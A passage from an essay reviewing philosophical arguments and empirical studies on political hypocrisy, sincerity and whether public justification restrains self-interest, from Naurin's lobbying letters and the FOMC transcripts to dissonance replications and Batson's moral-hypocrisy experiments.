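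Critics also worry that sincere judges would write too many separate opinions, which might weaken precedent and strain relations between colleagues. Schwartzman finds little evidence of either effect, and notes that courts in some stable legal systems routinely publish each judge's opinion separately.

Schwartzman's principle concerns people's beliefs rather than their motives. Suppose an official supports a law for her brother's sake but also believes that the danger to children is enough to justify it. She can sincerely say that it is. She becomes a hypocrite, in the sense used here, if she says that she is acting for the children. Even if she avoids saying this, she may still mislead. Schwartzman retells a story about St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He said "Not far away" and rowed on, misleading them without telling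 a lie.

### Markovits, Warren and Gaus

The political scientist Elizabeth Markovits thinks demanding sincerity can make public debate worse, although she accepts that courts and voter registration depend on sincerity. Listeners tend to assume that a sincere speaker is right. *When liars are considered honest* (Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar confusion in politics, where people may judge honesty by sincerity instead of accuracy. The demand also rewards speakers who make a show of speaking plainly. Markovits mentions Senator John McCain, who campaigned for president in 2000 from a bus called the Straight Talk Express. Machiavelli likewise promised the Medici a book without rhetorical ornament and then advised rulers to conceal their motives. Listeners may also distrust people who joke, tell stories or get angry, and Markovits thinks this has hurt women and minorities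 most.

Her other objection is that motives are mixed and largely unknowable. She imagines someone who, much like the official, supports an environmental rule both because it is right and because a relative will profit from it. Following Hannah Arendt, who connected the hunt for hypocrites with the Terror in revolutionary France, she recommends judging what people say and do: whether their facts are correct, whether they are consistent and what values their conduct expresses. One would then ask the official whether the pipes are dangerous and whether the law treats all landlords alike. One could also require the official to declare her family's business interests, which are a matter of record.

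Neblo wants more challenges to people's motives and Markovits wants fewer. Neblo is right that an unchallenged hypocrite can exploit everyone else's good faith, but his remedy depends on detecting insincerity, and he admits that people can hide their motives even from themselves. In practice, someone challenging a motive would have to point to inconsistent conduct, which is the evidence Markovits recommends.

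Mark Warren, a theorist of democracy whom she quotes, objects to making civility a condition of taking part in deliberation. If only people who already respected their opponents and wanted consensus could take part, deliberation would be limited to the easy kinds of politics. On this view, the rules of debate have to work for people who lack the right attitudes, so the official may take part whatever she feels, and opponents who despise her may answer.

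Gerald Gaus questioned a different part of Rawls's picture, the idea that citizens should justify laws with reasons they share. He thought people could accept the same law for different reasons, a view philosophers call convergence. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends this approach, starting from the principle that a coercive law is justified only if every reasonable citizen has reason to accept it. A tenant might support new pipes for her child's health, a landlord because they make his building more valuable, and a Christian out of duty to her neighbour. If each has a good enough reason, the official's own reason doesn't matter to the justification.

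Gaus was not recommending insincerity, and had himself defended a sincerity requirement in the 1990s. Convergence removes one temptation to pretend, since the Christian can state her real reason, but the official is still tempted because her brother's profits give nobody else a reason to vote for the law. Convergence also makes it harder to restrain the official, because people who support a law for unrelated reasons have not agreed on a principle they could hold her to when the next law comes up.

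### How bad is political hypocrisy?

The political theorist Judith Shklar thought that liberals should fear cruelty more than hypocrisy, which she called "one of the few vices to bolster liberal democracy". She argued that people who must live together despite deep disagreements need some pretence, and that exposing an opponent as a hypocrite is an easy substitute for showing that he is wrong. She would probably have cared less about the official's greed than about whether children drank safe water.

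Ruth Grant, in *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997), used Machiavelli and Rousseau to argue that politics makes hypocrisy unavoidable. Politicians need the voluntary help of people whose interests differ from their own, so they flatter them and claim to share their principles. She thought a person of integrity might sometimes do this for a good cause. That would excuse a reformer who flattered a vain senator to get the pipes replaced, but hardly the official, who only wants to help her brother's company.

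In *Political Hypocrisy* (2008), David Runciman distinguished the everyday hypocrisy of politics from hypocrisy about hypocrisy, which he considered worse. The official's pretence of concern is the everyday kind. She would commit the worse kind if she ran for higher office claiming to be the one politician with nothing to hide.

Ben Jones (2015), in *Authenticity in Political Discourse*, replies that such writers make authenticity look impossible by asking too much of it. He argues that authenticity allows persuasive rhetoric and even some concealment and deception. More importantly, representatives make many decisions when the public is absent and cannot influence them, so voters need to know how they will act then. The official's fair law, for example, still has to be turned into detailed regulations and contracts. Someone who cared about the children would probably choose the contractor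 who did the safest work, but the official will be inclined to choose her brother.

This is a good reason to care about motives, and the defenders of hypocrisy do not fully answer it, but motives are still hard to see. Jones defends public criticism of hypocrisy as a way to limit it, and critics usually have to start with a visible gap between words and conduct. In the official's case, they would do better to demand the contracts than to ask whether she cares about children.

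### What trust needs and what restraint needs

Sincerity matters most for trust. According to *When Public Reason Fails Us*, people with a sense of justice want to treat others fairly only if they are reasonably sure that others will do the same. They get no such assurance from an insincere argument, however good it is. Sincerity also matters for respect, and for legitimacy as Rawls and Schwartzman understand it. Neblo says a majority that imposes its will through "polite lies" shows him no respect worth having. Even if the lead-pipe law is entirely justified, tenants who learn about the brother may still feel that the official used them.

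Restraint requires a standard that other people can apply to the speaker. Once the official has said that a certain amount of lead in the water justifies the expense of new pipes, tenants in buildings owned by her department can test their water and quote her. They don't need to know whether she meant it. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, explains how insincere speakers can help to create such standards. He imagines people on a beach forming a human chain to save a swimmer. The tallest argues that the tallest person should go in front, though he wants to be photographed with the swimmer in his arms. The others may reject his conclusion but still agree that height is relevant, and then anyone can use height as an argument. If he instead says openly that he will help only if he goes in front, he is bargaining, and no shared standard is created.

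The standard also has to be clear enough for others to check. Rawls thought that principles of justice should tell people clearly what to do and let others verify whether they have done it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that good faith can be enough. His example was Britain during the Second World War, when everyone was expected to "do his bit" and nobody could say exactly how much that was. The example is persuasive about people who were mostly trying, but it doesn't help anyone dealing with a hypocrite, who could claim to have done his bit whatever he had done.

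Matthew Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, similarly distinguishes expressive sincerity, which is thinking what one says, from discursive integrity, which is taking responsibility for it by defending or modifying it when others disagree. A sincere person who answers every objection with "it's just my opinion" lacks discursive integrity. Some philosophers seem to have integrity without sincerity, since they will defend a position endlessly while leaving their listeners unsure whether they believe it. Chrisman thinks public debate needs both. He also mentions the philosopher Mark Lance's example of an imaginary politician who justifies his claims skilfully and retracts them when he meets a good objection, but never acts on any of them. People who only hear this politician argue will find nothing wrong, so they also need to see what he does.

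## Does speaking before an audience make people less self-serving?

If an audience makes speakers drop the language of self-interest, as Elster predicted, the same people should sound more selfish in private than in public. This is hard to check because private talk rarely leaves a record, and people who know a researcher is recording them are no longer speaking in private. A change in European law allowed the Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin to get around this problem.

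### Lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm

In 2001 the European Union adopted new rules on public access to its documents, and the European Commission, its executive, applied them even to letters it had received long before. This let Naurin collect about seventy letters that companies and business associations had sent to Commission officials in confidence, as he explains in *Taking Transparency Seriously*. He compared them with letters to Swedish ministries, which become public on arrival. Both sets came from the chemicals, transport and electronics industries and concerned environmental policy, where it is fairly easy to distinguish a company's interest in profit from the common good.

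Naurin also conducted 18 interviews with lobbying consultants. He gave them an invented client, a road transport organisation that wanted to stop or soften an environmental proposal. Consultants in Brussels advised the client on what to tell the Commission, and those in Stockholm advised it on what to tell the ministries. Naurin argued that lobbyists, who may seem an odd choice for a test of public spirit, need a good reputation because an official finds it easier to defend rules against a greedy polluter than against a company that seems to benefit society.

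If Elster's prediction were right, the Swedish lobbyists should have argued less selfishly in public than in private. In *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?*, Naurin reports that industry lobbyists instead stressed their own group's interests more in public. But even in the most secretive meetings, successful lobbyists argued their case rather than just bargaining. Naurin's book *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007) concludes that business lobbyists have to adapt to the norms of public debate even in private.

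The main weakness of the comparison is that Brussels and Stockholm differ in more than openness. Swedish officials may be more used to industry bodies that speak frankly for their industry, for example. Elster's prediction could still be right, but only if such differences were large enough to reverse the apparent effect of publicity. The interviews also record only what consultants advised, which clients may not follow.

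The private letters are less surprising given that a Commission official is also an audience. She can help the lobbyist or refuse to, and she will probably have to defend her decision to superiors and other departments. She can't tell them that a rule should be dropped because it would hurt a trucking company's profits, so the lobbyist has to give her a reason she can repeat. This fits one of the motives Elster listed, winning over neutral people, which doesn't require a public. A study by Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions alongside Naurin's work, also found public-spirited discussion in obscure EU committees.

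### Citizens and constituents

Naurin explains why lobbyists would sound more selfish in public by pointing out that theorists disagree about who the public is. Those who favour public deliberation imagine an audience of citizens who want to hear about the common good and are open to argument, while negotiation theorists imagine constituents who know what they want and expect their representative to fight for it. A trade association's constituents are its members, who pay for its lobbying and, in Stockholm, can read its letters. Naurin's *Backstage behaviour?* (2007) concludes that the results support the negotiation theorists, but that their theory cannot explain how lobbyists behave in private.

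Naurin therefore measures publicity by the variety of an audience rather than its size. To him, a speech to a thousand like-minded members is less public than a speech to fifty people who include opponents, possible allies, independent experts and the speaker's parents. Elster's mechanism should be strongest before the mixed audience. A politician at a huge rally of loyal supporters may feel hardly any pressure to be impartial.

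The sociologist Nina Eliasoph found something similar among people who had no paying members to please. She spent two and a half years with civic groups in one suburban region of the United States. The groups included anti-drug volunteers, a high school parents' group, a country-western dance club, campaigners against toxic waste and a peace vigil, according to Gamson's (1999) review of her book *Avoiding Politics*. People often voiced broad political concerns in whispers or in private conversation and dropped them as the audience grew. Their public statements were "more insistently selfish" than what they whispered. Eliasoph (1998), in *The evaporation of politics in the US public sphere*, wrote that "the more hidden the context, the more public-spirited conversation was possible."

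The activists could speak in a public-spirited way. Eliasoph's *Activists carving out a place in the public sphere for discussion* (1998) describes a meeting where a campaigner concerned with an incinerator site told the others, "We're not doing this for ourselves". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, activists used more self-regarding arguments when they spoke in public than in backroom conversation.

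Volunteers went further and insisted that self-interest was their only motive. Eliasoph's chapter *"Close to home" and "for the children"* (1998) reports that they repeatedly said people get involved only for their own children or on issues that affect them personally. Eliasoph did not believe them. She thought they wanted to feel that good citizens could make a difference, and that talking about self-interest helped them keep that feeling without facing problems as large as nuclear war.

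If Eliasoph is right, the volunteers were unusual hypocrites, since they professed a selfish motive that was not really theirs. In these groups it was apparently more respectable to be a practical parent than someone with opinions about the state of the world, and people adjusted what they said accordingly. This conflicts with Elster's assumption that the respectable motive is always the impartial one. Eliasoph's evidence is ethnographic, from one region and one period, so we cannot infer from it how common this is. But together with Naurin's letters, it makes it hard to argue that a larger audience reliably produces more impartial talk.

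### What legislators do on camera

Results from parliaments, which are closer to the assemblies Elster had in mind, support his view more. In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues studied speeches from legislatures in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They coded each speech for how fully the speaker justified a demand, whether the justification appealed to the common good or to a group's interest, and how respectfully the speaker treated other groups and opposing arguments. Speakers in public sessions tended to justify their demands more fully and appeal more to the common good, while those in closed committees tended to show more respect for their opponents.

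This supports the claim about speech, at least for elected politicians, who have to appeal to voters outside any single interest group. It is much weaker evidence about conduct. Committees usually deal with a bill before the full chamber does, so most parties have decided how to vote before the public debate and use it to explain themselves to the country. Naurin similarly objects that floor debates are not real decision-making situations. He also thinks the coding scheme tries to measure too much at once and does not clearly separate argument from cooperative deal-making, where one side offers X in return for Y.

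### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers a better chance to compare how the same body made real decisions before and after it had an audience. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that the tapes were later recorded over. In 1993 it emerged that transcripts going back many years had survived, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Like Naurin's confidential letters, the older transcripts record people who did not expect outsiders to read their words.

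Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), compared what members said before and after the change and found that they became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. The explanation is that experts worry about their careers, and someone who contradicts a highly regarded colleague and turns out to be wrong looks foolish to anyone who reads the transcript.

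Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat reached a more favourable verdict on openness in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts text by topic and compared new members with experienced ones, assuming that newcomers have more reputation left to build. Both groups lived through the same economy under the same chairman, Alan Greenspan, which makes this a useful check on a simple before-and-after comparison. After 1993 the newcomers prepared better, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy, but they also conformed more when it discussed policy. Their influence on what others went on to talk about suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

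Neither study directly tests whether publicity makes people less selfish, because committee members had no obvious private stake in the interest rate. They did have reputations to protect, and both the extra preparation and the extra deference would have helped with that. An audience seems to have made them more careful about how they looked. That helps the public only when the behavior that makes members look good also serves the public, as preparing more did and dissenting less did not.

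### Why a watched negotiator holds out

Four years before the Federal Reserve study, Stasavage published a formal model of how an audience can make negotiators more stubborn. Its main assumption is that constituents are unsure whether their representative shares their aims. They can't easily tell a sensible compromise from a sell-out, so a loyal representative may refuse a good offer merely to show his loyalty.

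In a hypothetical case, a union negotiator can accept a pay deal worth 60 to her members or hold out for one worth 100, which she has a 40 per cent chance of getting. If she fails, they get nothing. Holding out is worth 40 on average, so in private a loyal negotiator takes the deal. But a negotiator who was too friendly with the employer would take it too, and the members know this. If a reputation for loyalty is worth more than 20 to her, she will hold out when the members can watch, leaving them 20 worse off on average.

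Stasavage predicted from this, in a passage that Naurin quotes, that open bargaining would bring "more uncompromising positions", more polarised debate and more frequent breakdowns. The model also explains the behaviour of Naurin's lobbyists quite well, since a trade association that sounds moderate in a public letter may lose the confidence of the companies that fund it. But secrecy also protects a disloyal negotiator who would settle for 30, and Stasavage accepted that openness helps constituents hold such people to account, so the model doesn't imply that bargaining should always be private. The better choice depends on whether constituents have more to fear from betrayal or from deadlock.

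Representatives who find an open meeting awkward can also do their real negotiating somewhere else. After EU governments opened some of their meetings, Margot Wallström, then a vice-president of the Commission, remarked that the important compromises now took place over lunches and dinners. Naurin calls this leakage and points out that it may leave weaker participants worse off than before if nobody invites them to lunch. Swedish municipalities have been free to open their committee meetings since 1994, and their choices hint at the same discomfort. By 2001, 49 did so as a rule and 54 occasionally, while 186 kept them closed. Some that had opened their meetings later closed them again because discussion in public had become too stiff. Nobody had studied leakage systematically when Naurin wrote about it, so this evidence is mostly anecdotal.

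### Shallow reasons

The political theorist Simone Chambers accepted in 2004 that a public forum pushes people to give better reasons, and reasons that a wide range of citizens could accept. But she argued that in practice it also favours "plebiscitory" reasons, meaning shallow or manipulative ones that please a crowd. In her view, people behind closed doors may appeal to narrower considerations but argue about them more seriously.

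A health minister who wants to close a small surgical unit might say in a private meeting that surgeons who rarely perform an operation lose more patients, and a colleague could ask how many operations are enough. In a televised debate, she might say that patients must come first. This sounds less partisan, but nobody can test it, and she could use the same words to defend keeping the unit open. Chambers's worry matters for restraint as well as for the quality of debate, because a speaker gives up nothing by adopting a slogan that fits every policy, and listeners cannot hold her to it later. A study that counted appeals to the common good would score the minister higher on television than in the meeting.

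John Pitseys, a Belgian researcher who was a political adviser during the 2010–11 negotiations over Belgium's state reform, defends openness against such criticisms. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, he concedes that publicity can encourage crowd-pleasing, conformity and bargaining, but argues that all of these also happen behind closed doors and that nobody can prove they are worse in public. Even in a closed room, a party negotiator may have to report back to a leader who will not let her change her mind, so secrecy may not give delegates the freedom Madison thought it did.

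Pitseys also argues that even if secret talks produced better decisions, only the negotiators would be in a position to judge whether they did. He thinks no reasonable citizen could accept letting negotiators assess their own work. He would allow secrecy where it respects impartiality between citizens, and he suggests political equality as the best standard for choosing between open and closed debate.

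This is a good argument about who should decide, and it is especially strong against powerful people who say they govern better unobserved. But it only partly answers Chambers. Even if nobody can prove that public debate is worse, it has not been proved better, and Pitseys does not claim that an audience makes speakers less self-serving. One can agree with him that citizens are entitled to watch and still expect a good deal of posturing.

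### Having to explain a selfish choice

None of the political studies shows someone giving up money because they had to justify taking it. Laboratory games can show this, although the sums are small. For *Justification and Cooperation* (2012), the economist Erte Xiao ran a game with 334 people. A computer chose one of three ways to divide money between a player and an anonymous partner: $10 for the player and $2 for the partner, $7 each, or $5 for the player and $9 for the partner. Only the player saw the choice. The player then reported a division to the partner, and both were paid according to the report even if it was false, so the player could always get $10 by lying if necessary.

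Each player also played a second version, in which the partner could first choose a safe $4 for each of them. A partner who let the player go ahead was trusting the player to be honest.

In half of the sessions, players had to write at least two explanations of their report for a stranger, who would see both the report and the truth. In the other half, a stranger would see both but get no explanation. Comparing the two separates the effect of having to explain oneself from the effect of somebody finding out. The stranger did not know who the player was and could not reward or punish anyone.

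Most players lied when they did not have to explain themselves. When the partner had first trusted the player and the computer had chosen the equal split, having to explain cut lying from 63 per cent to 39 per cent. It had no significant effect in the other five comparisons. Without the partner's prior trust, 55 per cent of players lied about the equal split even when they had to explain themselves.

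Xiao attributes this pattern to what players thought the stranger expected of them. Among players who had to explain themselves, 89 per cent thought the stranger wanted the truth when a trusting partner was due an equal share, compared with 77 per cent when trust was not involved. Only about a quarter thought so when the truth would have left the player with $5 and the partner with $9.

Her model puts this into a formula. A player's satisfaction from an action *s* is

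π(*s*) − *k* × |π(*s*) − π(*t*)|

where π(*s*) is the money the action brings, π(*t*) is the money from doing what the player believes the audience expects, and *k* is how much the player minds falling short of that expectation. Xiao assumes that *k* rises when people are more likely to have to justify themselves. Suppose a lie brings $10 and the truth $7. If the audience expects the truth, lying is worth 10 − 3*k* and honesty is worth 7, so the player tells the truth only if *k* is greater than 1. With *k* at 1.5, for example, the lie is worth just 5.5. If the audience would accept the lie, honesty is worth 7 − 3*k*, which is always less than 10, and no amount of pressure to explain will produce it.

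The experiment is suggestive, but it rests on a single significant result (p = 0.02), from a condition with about 87 people. That result would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons, though Xiao had predicted that the effect would be most likely in that condition. Players also made their choices before Xiao asked them what the stranger expected, so some may have decided what to do and then concluded that the stranger would approve, even though they could earn money for guessing correctly.

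Being able to speak may have the opposite effect from having to explain oneself. Xiao describes an experiment by James Andreoni and Justin Rao with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Players gave less when they could send the recipient a message, possibly because a kind word or an excuse made it easier to keep the money. They gave more when the recipient could send them a request.

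### Audience, norms and stakes

Other experiments support Xiao's view that people respond to an audience when they know what it expects. Erik de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues found that having to justify themselves helped people coordinate their use of a shared resource when they knew how large it was, presumably because everyone could then work out a fair share. David De Cremer and Eric van Dijk found that people with large endowments contributed more to a common fund if they expected to meet the group afterwards and explain their contributions. As Xiao notes, people in these two experiments also lost their anonymity, so shame at being identified may explain part of the effect. That makes it harder to isolate the effect of justification, but it also makes the experiments more like politics, where people usually know who is speaking.

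A minister defending a complicated trade agreement has no clear expectation to meet, because listeners disagree about what would be fair. Pressure to justify oneself should therefore be most effective against plain breaches of a shared rule, such as lying to someone who trusted you, and least effective in the disputes that make up most of politics.

It also matters whose approval the speaker needs. De Bruycker (2018), in *Why lobbying in Brussels is not always an obscure activity*, found that media attention helps EU lobbyists get what they want only if they manage to present their position as in the public interest. This need not contradict Naurin, because a lobbyist who depends on outsiders has to appeal to them, while one who is mainly worried about keeping his members has reason to sound combative. However, De Bruycker's finding concerns how lobbyists present their position, and they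 could change that without asking for less.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns high stakes. In Xiao's model, the size of the temptation makes no difference because the discomfort of disappointing the audience grows in proportion to the gain. A player with *k* above 1 would be as honest about $3 million as about $3. The model assumes this proportionality, which is not safe to extend to rulers because the most anyone in her experiment could gain by lying was $5.

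Timing may matter as much as the stakes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued in 1985 that people who expect to justify a decision they have not yet made tend to adopt the audience's view if they know it, and to anticipate objections if they don't. People who have already committed themselves instead put their effort into finding arguments for what they have done.

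## Do people come to believe or live up to what they say?

Elster claims that hypocrites eventually come to believe what they say. Tetlock's point about people who have already committed themselves complicates this claim, because hypocrites could come to believe different things. Suppose a minister closes hospitals in districts that voted against her and says she is doing it for efficiency. She might come to care about efficiency, and then she would also have to close a wasteful hospital in her own district. Or she might only come to believe that the closures she wanted were efficient. That belief would be just as sincere, but it would ease her conscience without restraining her.

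### Discomfort and reminders

The usual explanation for such changes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing and thinking another. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a boring task and then paid them $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task more favourably than those who received $20. Festinger reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie, but students who received $1 lacked that excuse and eased their discomfort by deciding that the task had been fairly interesting.

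There is usually more than one way to get rid of the discomfort. Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, models a person who divides money with a stranger and wants both to keep it and to be fair. He can take less, or he can persuade himself that a larger share is fair. In a simplified version of the model, with $10 to divide, his satisfaction is

*y* − *a*(*y* − *f*) − *s*(*f* − 5)

where *y* is what he takes, *f* is what he believes is his fair share, and 5 is what an impartial person would give him. Each dollar he takes beyond what he thinks fair causes him discomfort *a*, and each dollar of self-deception has a mental cost *s*. Suppose *a* is 2. If *s* is 0.5, he does best to take all $10 and believe that he deserves it, which is worth 7.5 to him. If *s* is 1.5, doing that is worth only 2.5, so he takes $5 and deceives himself about nothing. He dislikes unfairness equally in both cases, and his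 conduct depends on how easily he can fool himself. Konow compared how people divided money between themselves and someone else with how they divided it between two strangers, and concluded that self-deception accounted for a substantial part of their unfairness.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offered an alternative to dissonance. He argued that stating a principle reminds people of something they already accept but were not thinking about, so their beliefs don't have to change. If Goodin is right, public justification could improve the conduct of an ordinary selfish politician who has some sense of fairness, but it would not affect a complete cynic, who accepts no such principles.

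### Debaters who believe the side they draw

Debating competitions are a good test of whether arguing changes belief, because the organisers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round the debaters learned the motion, for example one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and had 15 minutes to prepare. They answered questions just before and just after the debate, and could win money for accurate answers.

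The two sides already disagreed about the facts by the end of the preparation time. Debaters defending a motion rated factual claims that favoured it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters attacking it did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Hearing the other side for an hour did not close either gap. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 did not clearly help either.

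These effects are only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, which comes closer to measuring what they cared about. There was no significant difference in how they divided it before the debate, and only a small one after. Elster had suggested that people end up with the preferences they were faking, but the evidence that the debaters' preferences changed is much weaker than the evidence that their beliefs about facts did.

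The debaters had also changed their minds before they spoke in public. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute this partly to preparation, since debaters spent more effort on arguments for their own side and then seem not to have corrected for that imbalance. Believing one's case may also help, because judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side.

This kind of self-persuasion makes people more confident of whatever they have to defend, fair or not. A ruler preparing to defend a land seizure will probably become surer that the facts justify it. Self-persuasion could help Elster's argument in one situation, where fear of the audience has already pushed the ruler towards a milder policy and arguing for that policy may make him a little more attached to it.

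### The dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories

After Festinger, dissonance researchers usually asked students to write an essay against their own opinion. They reminded some students that they could refuse and told the others to write. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse would feel more dissonance and change their minds more, because they could not blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

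Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment with 4,898 participants in 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees at their own university. Reminding them that they were free to refuse made no difference. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy after writing averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. Students who wrote about something else averaged 2.14, so arguing for higher fees moved opinion by about half a point and left the writers still firmly opposed.

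The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that even students who got no reminder had felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that researchers had counted earlier experiments as support for the theory even when participants without a reminder felt even freer than these students. They also reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type and found an average of roughly 17 people per condition, while the 1983 experiment they had chosen to replicate had ten. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, which has other support, but this particular evidence now looks weak.

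The half-point shift still needs explaining. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote on a neutral topic, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who argued for the policy, the ones who felt worst ended up liking it least, which counts against the idea that discomfort drives the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves a little by thinking of reasons, as the debaters did. If so, a president who reads out a speechwriter's text may not be persuaded even this much, because someone else thought of the reasons.

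### Advocating a standard, then remembering one's lapses

It would matter less that beliefs change only slightly if people still lived up to what they said. The most encouraging evidence that they do comes from a procedure psychologists call induced hypocrisy, in which people first promote a standard and then recall occasions when they broke it (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*).

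Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues (1994) asked sexually active students to record a talk urging teenagers to use condoms, and then to recall times when they had not used one themselves. When the students could later buy condoms cheaply and in private, more than four in five did. Among students who had completed only one of these steps, or neither, half or fewer bought any. Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues (1992) ran a similar experiment with women leaving a university swimming pool in California. Some of the women signed a poster telling other people to take shorter showers and answered questions about their own habits. Their showers then averaged about three and a half minutes, compared with about five for women whom nobody had approached.

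The students bought their condoms alone and the swimmers did not know that anyone was timing them, so neither group had much reason to fear an audience. This makes the results better evidence for an inner motive than anything that happens in a parliament. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies, nine of them unpublished, and found that the procedure improved both people's intentions and their behavior.

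It is less clear that the advocacy causes the change in behaviour. Priolo and colleagues also found that recalling lapses could change behaviour by itself. But experiments that put more emphasis on the standard tend to find larger effects, so stating it probably adds something. Fointiat (2008) found that people changed their behaviour more after writing the advocacy as a group than after writing it alone, which may be relevant to cabinets and parties that write their manifestos together.

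Too few of the studies measured discomfort to show whether dissonance explains the effect. Goodin's account fits at least as well, because the participants already approved of condoms and of saving water. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, which reports five experiments, likewise emphasises people noticing that they have departed from a social norm, whereas earlier explanations emphasised a threatened self-image.

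This limits how far the experiments support Elster. His hypocrite may not accept the principle at all, and then reminding him of his lapses will have no effect. It also matters who does the reminding. A student who recalls her own lapses for a researcher has little reason to dispute them, whereas a prime minister usually hears about his from the opposition and can dismiss them as an attack.

### Appearing fair while choosing selfishly

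The psychologist Daniel Batson studied what people did when they had an easy way to look fair. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes, he asked participants to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered tickets for a $30 raffle, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The participants chose in private, and the stranger would think that chance had decided. Sixteen out of 20 gave themselves the raffle task, and only one of the 16 said that this was the morally right choice.

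Batson then gave a new group a coin and told them that most people thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin. Ten out of 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the raffle task. A fair coin would give nine or more of them that task only about once in a hundred times. Nine of the ten who didn't flip the coin also took the raffle task. Flipping the coin evidently made no difference to who got which task, but people who flipped it rated the morality of their choice at 7.3 out of 9, compared with 4.0 for those who didn't.

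When Batson labelled the sides of the coin, 24 of the 28 people who flipped it still got the better task, so confusion about heads and tails does not explain this result. In a later experiment, researchers secretly watched the flips. People who lost the toss and took the better task anyway, or manipulated the flip until it favoured them, rated their own conduct at 5.6, while people who took the task without flipping rated theirs at 3.9.

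Batson thinks such people deceive themselves by not comparing what they did with what they believe is right. Two changes to the experiment made the comparison harder to avoid. When participants sat facing a mirror, those who flipped the coin took the better task half the time, as chance would predict, though only 23 people in the whole experiment flipped it. In another version, participants could give up an advantage so that both sides received equal rewards. The share who did so rose from 38 to 83 per cent when Batson first asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's place. The mirror seems to have worked much as remembering unprotected sex did for Stone's students, for whom merely knowing the standard was also not enough.

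Claiming to be fair can even make people less generous. The encyclopedia also describes an ultimatum game by Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan in which one player offered another a share of $10. The second player could refuse the offer but did not know the total. Offers averaged $3.54, but they fell to $2.61 when they were labeled fair. They rose to $4.67 when an independent third party was going to judge their fairness.

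### Lowering the standard

Batson's participants kept their standard but avoided thinking about it. People can also change their standard. Rustichini and Villeval (2014), in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, asked 83 students in Lyon which divisions of money they considered fair and how they would divide it themselves. At least a week later, the same students played for real money and answered the fairness questions again.

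In the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, the deciding players expected to give away about 27 per cent of the money but gave 18 per cent. Their idea of the smallest fair gift fell from 22 per cent to about 16. Players whose gifts fell further below what they had predicted also lowered their standard further. But the most selfish could not lower it enough to make their own gifts count as fair, so there was apparently some limit to what they could make themselves believe.

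In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the players offered 35 per cent, almost exactly what they had predicted, and on average their standards did not change significantly. The other player's power to refuse seems to have kept both their offers and their principles steady. People bent their principles most when nobody could stop them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that conscience will restrain people who are not accountable to others.

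Students who received gifts in the dictator game also lowered their idea of the smallest fair gift, from 26 per cent to 21. If citizens do the same, a ruler who breaks his own principle may find that his audience comes to expect less of him. No group answered the questions twice without playing in between, so experience of the games could explain some of the change, but it would not easily explain why standards fell in the dictator game and held in the ultimatum game.

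Researchers have also studied moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after behaving well. In an early experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a job. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and estimated the average effect at about a third of a standard deviation. The studies had only about 80 participants each, so the true effect may well be smaller.

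Licensing and induced hypocrisy seem like opposites, but both can occur. A person who has just condemned corruption may see that as a credit to her character, or she may remember the gifts she accepted last year. Which she does probably depends on what the people around her bring up, and a powerful person's staff tend to bring up the achievements.

### Accountability before and after a decision

In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability often fails to improve people's judgment. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached the decision than in whether it suits anyone. Under these conditions, people consider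 more of the evidence.

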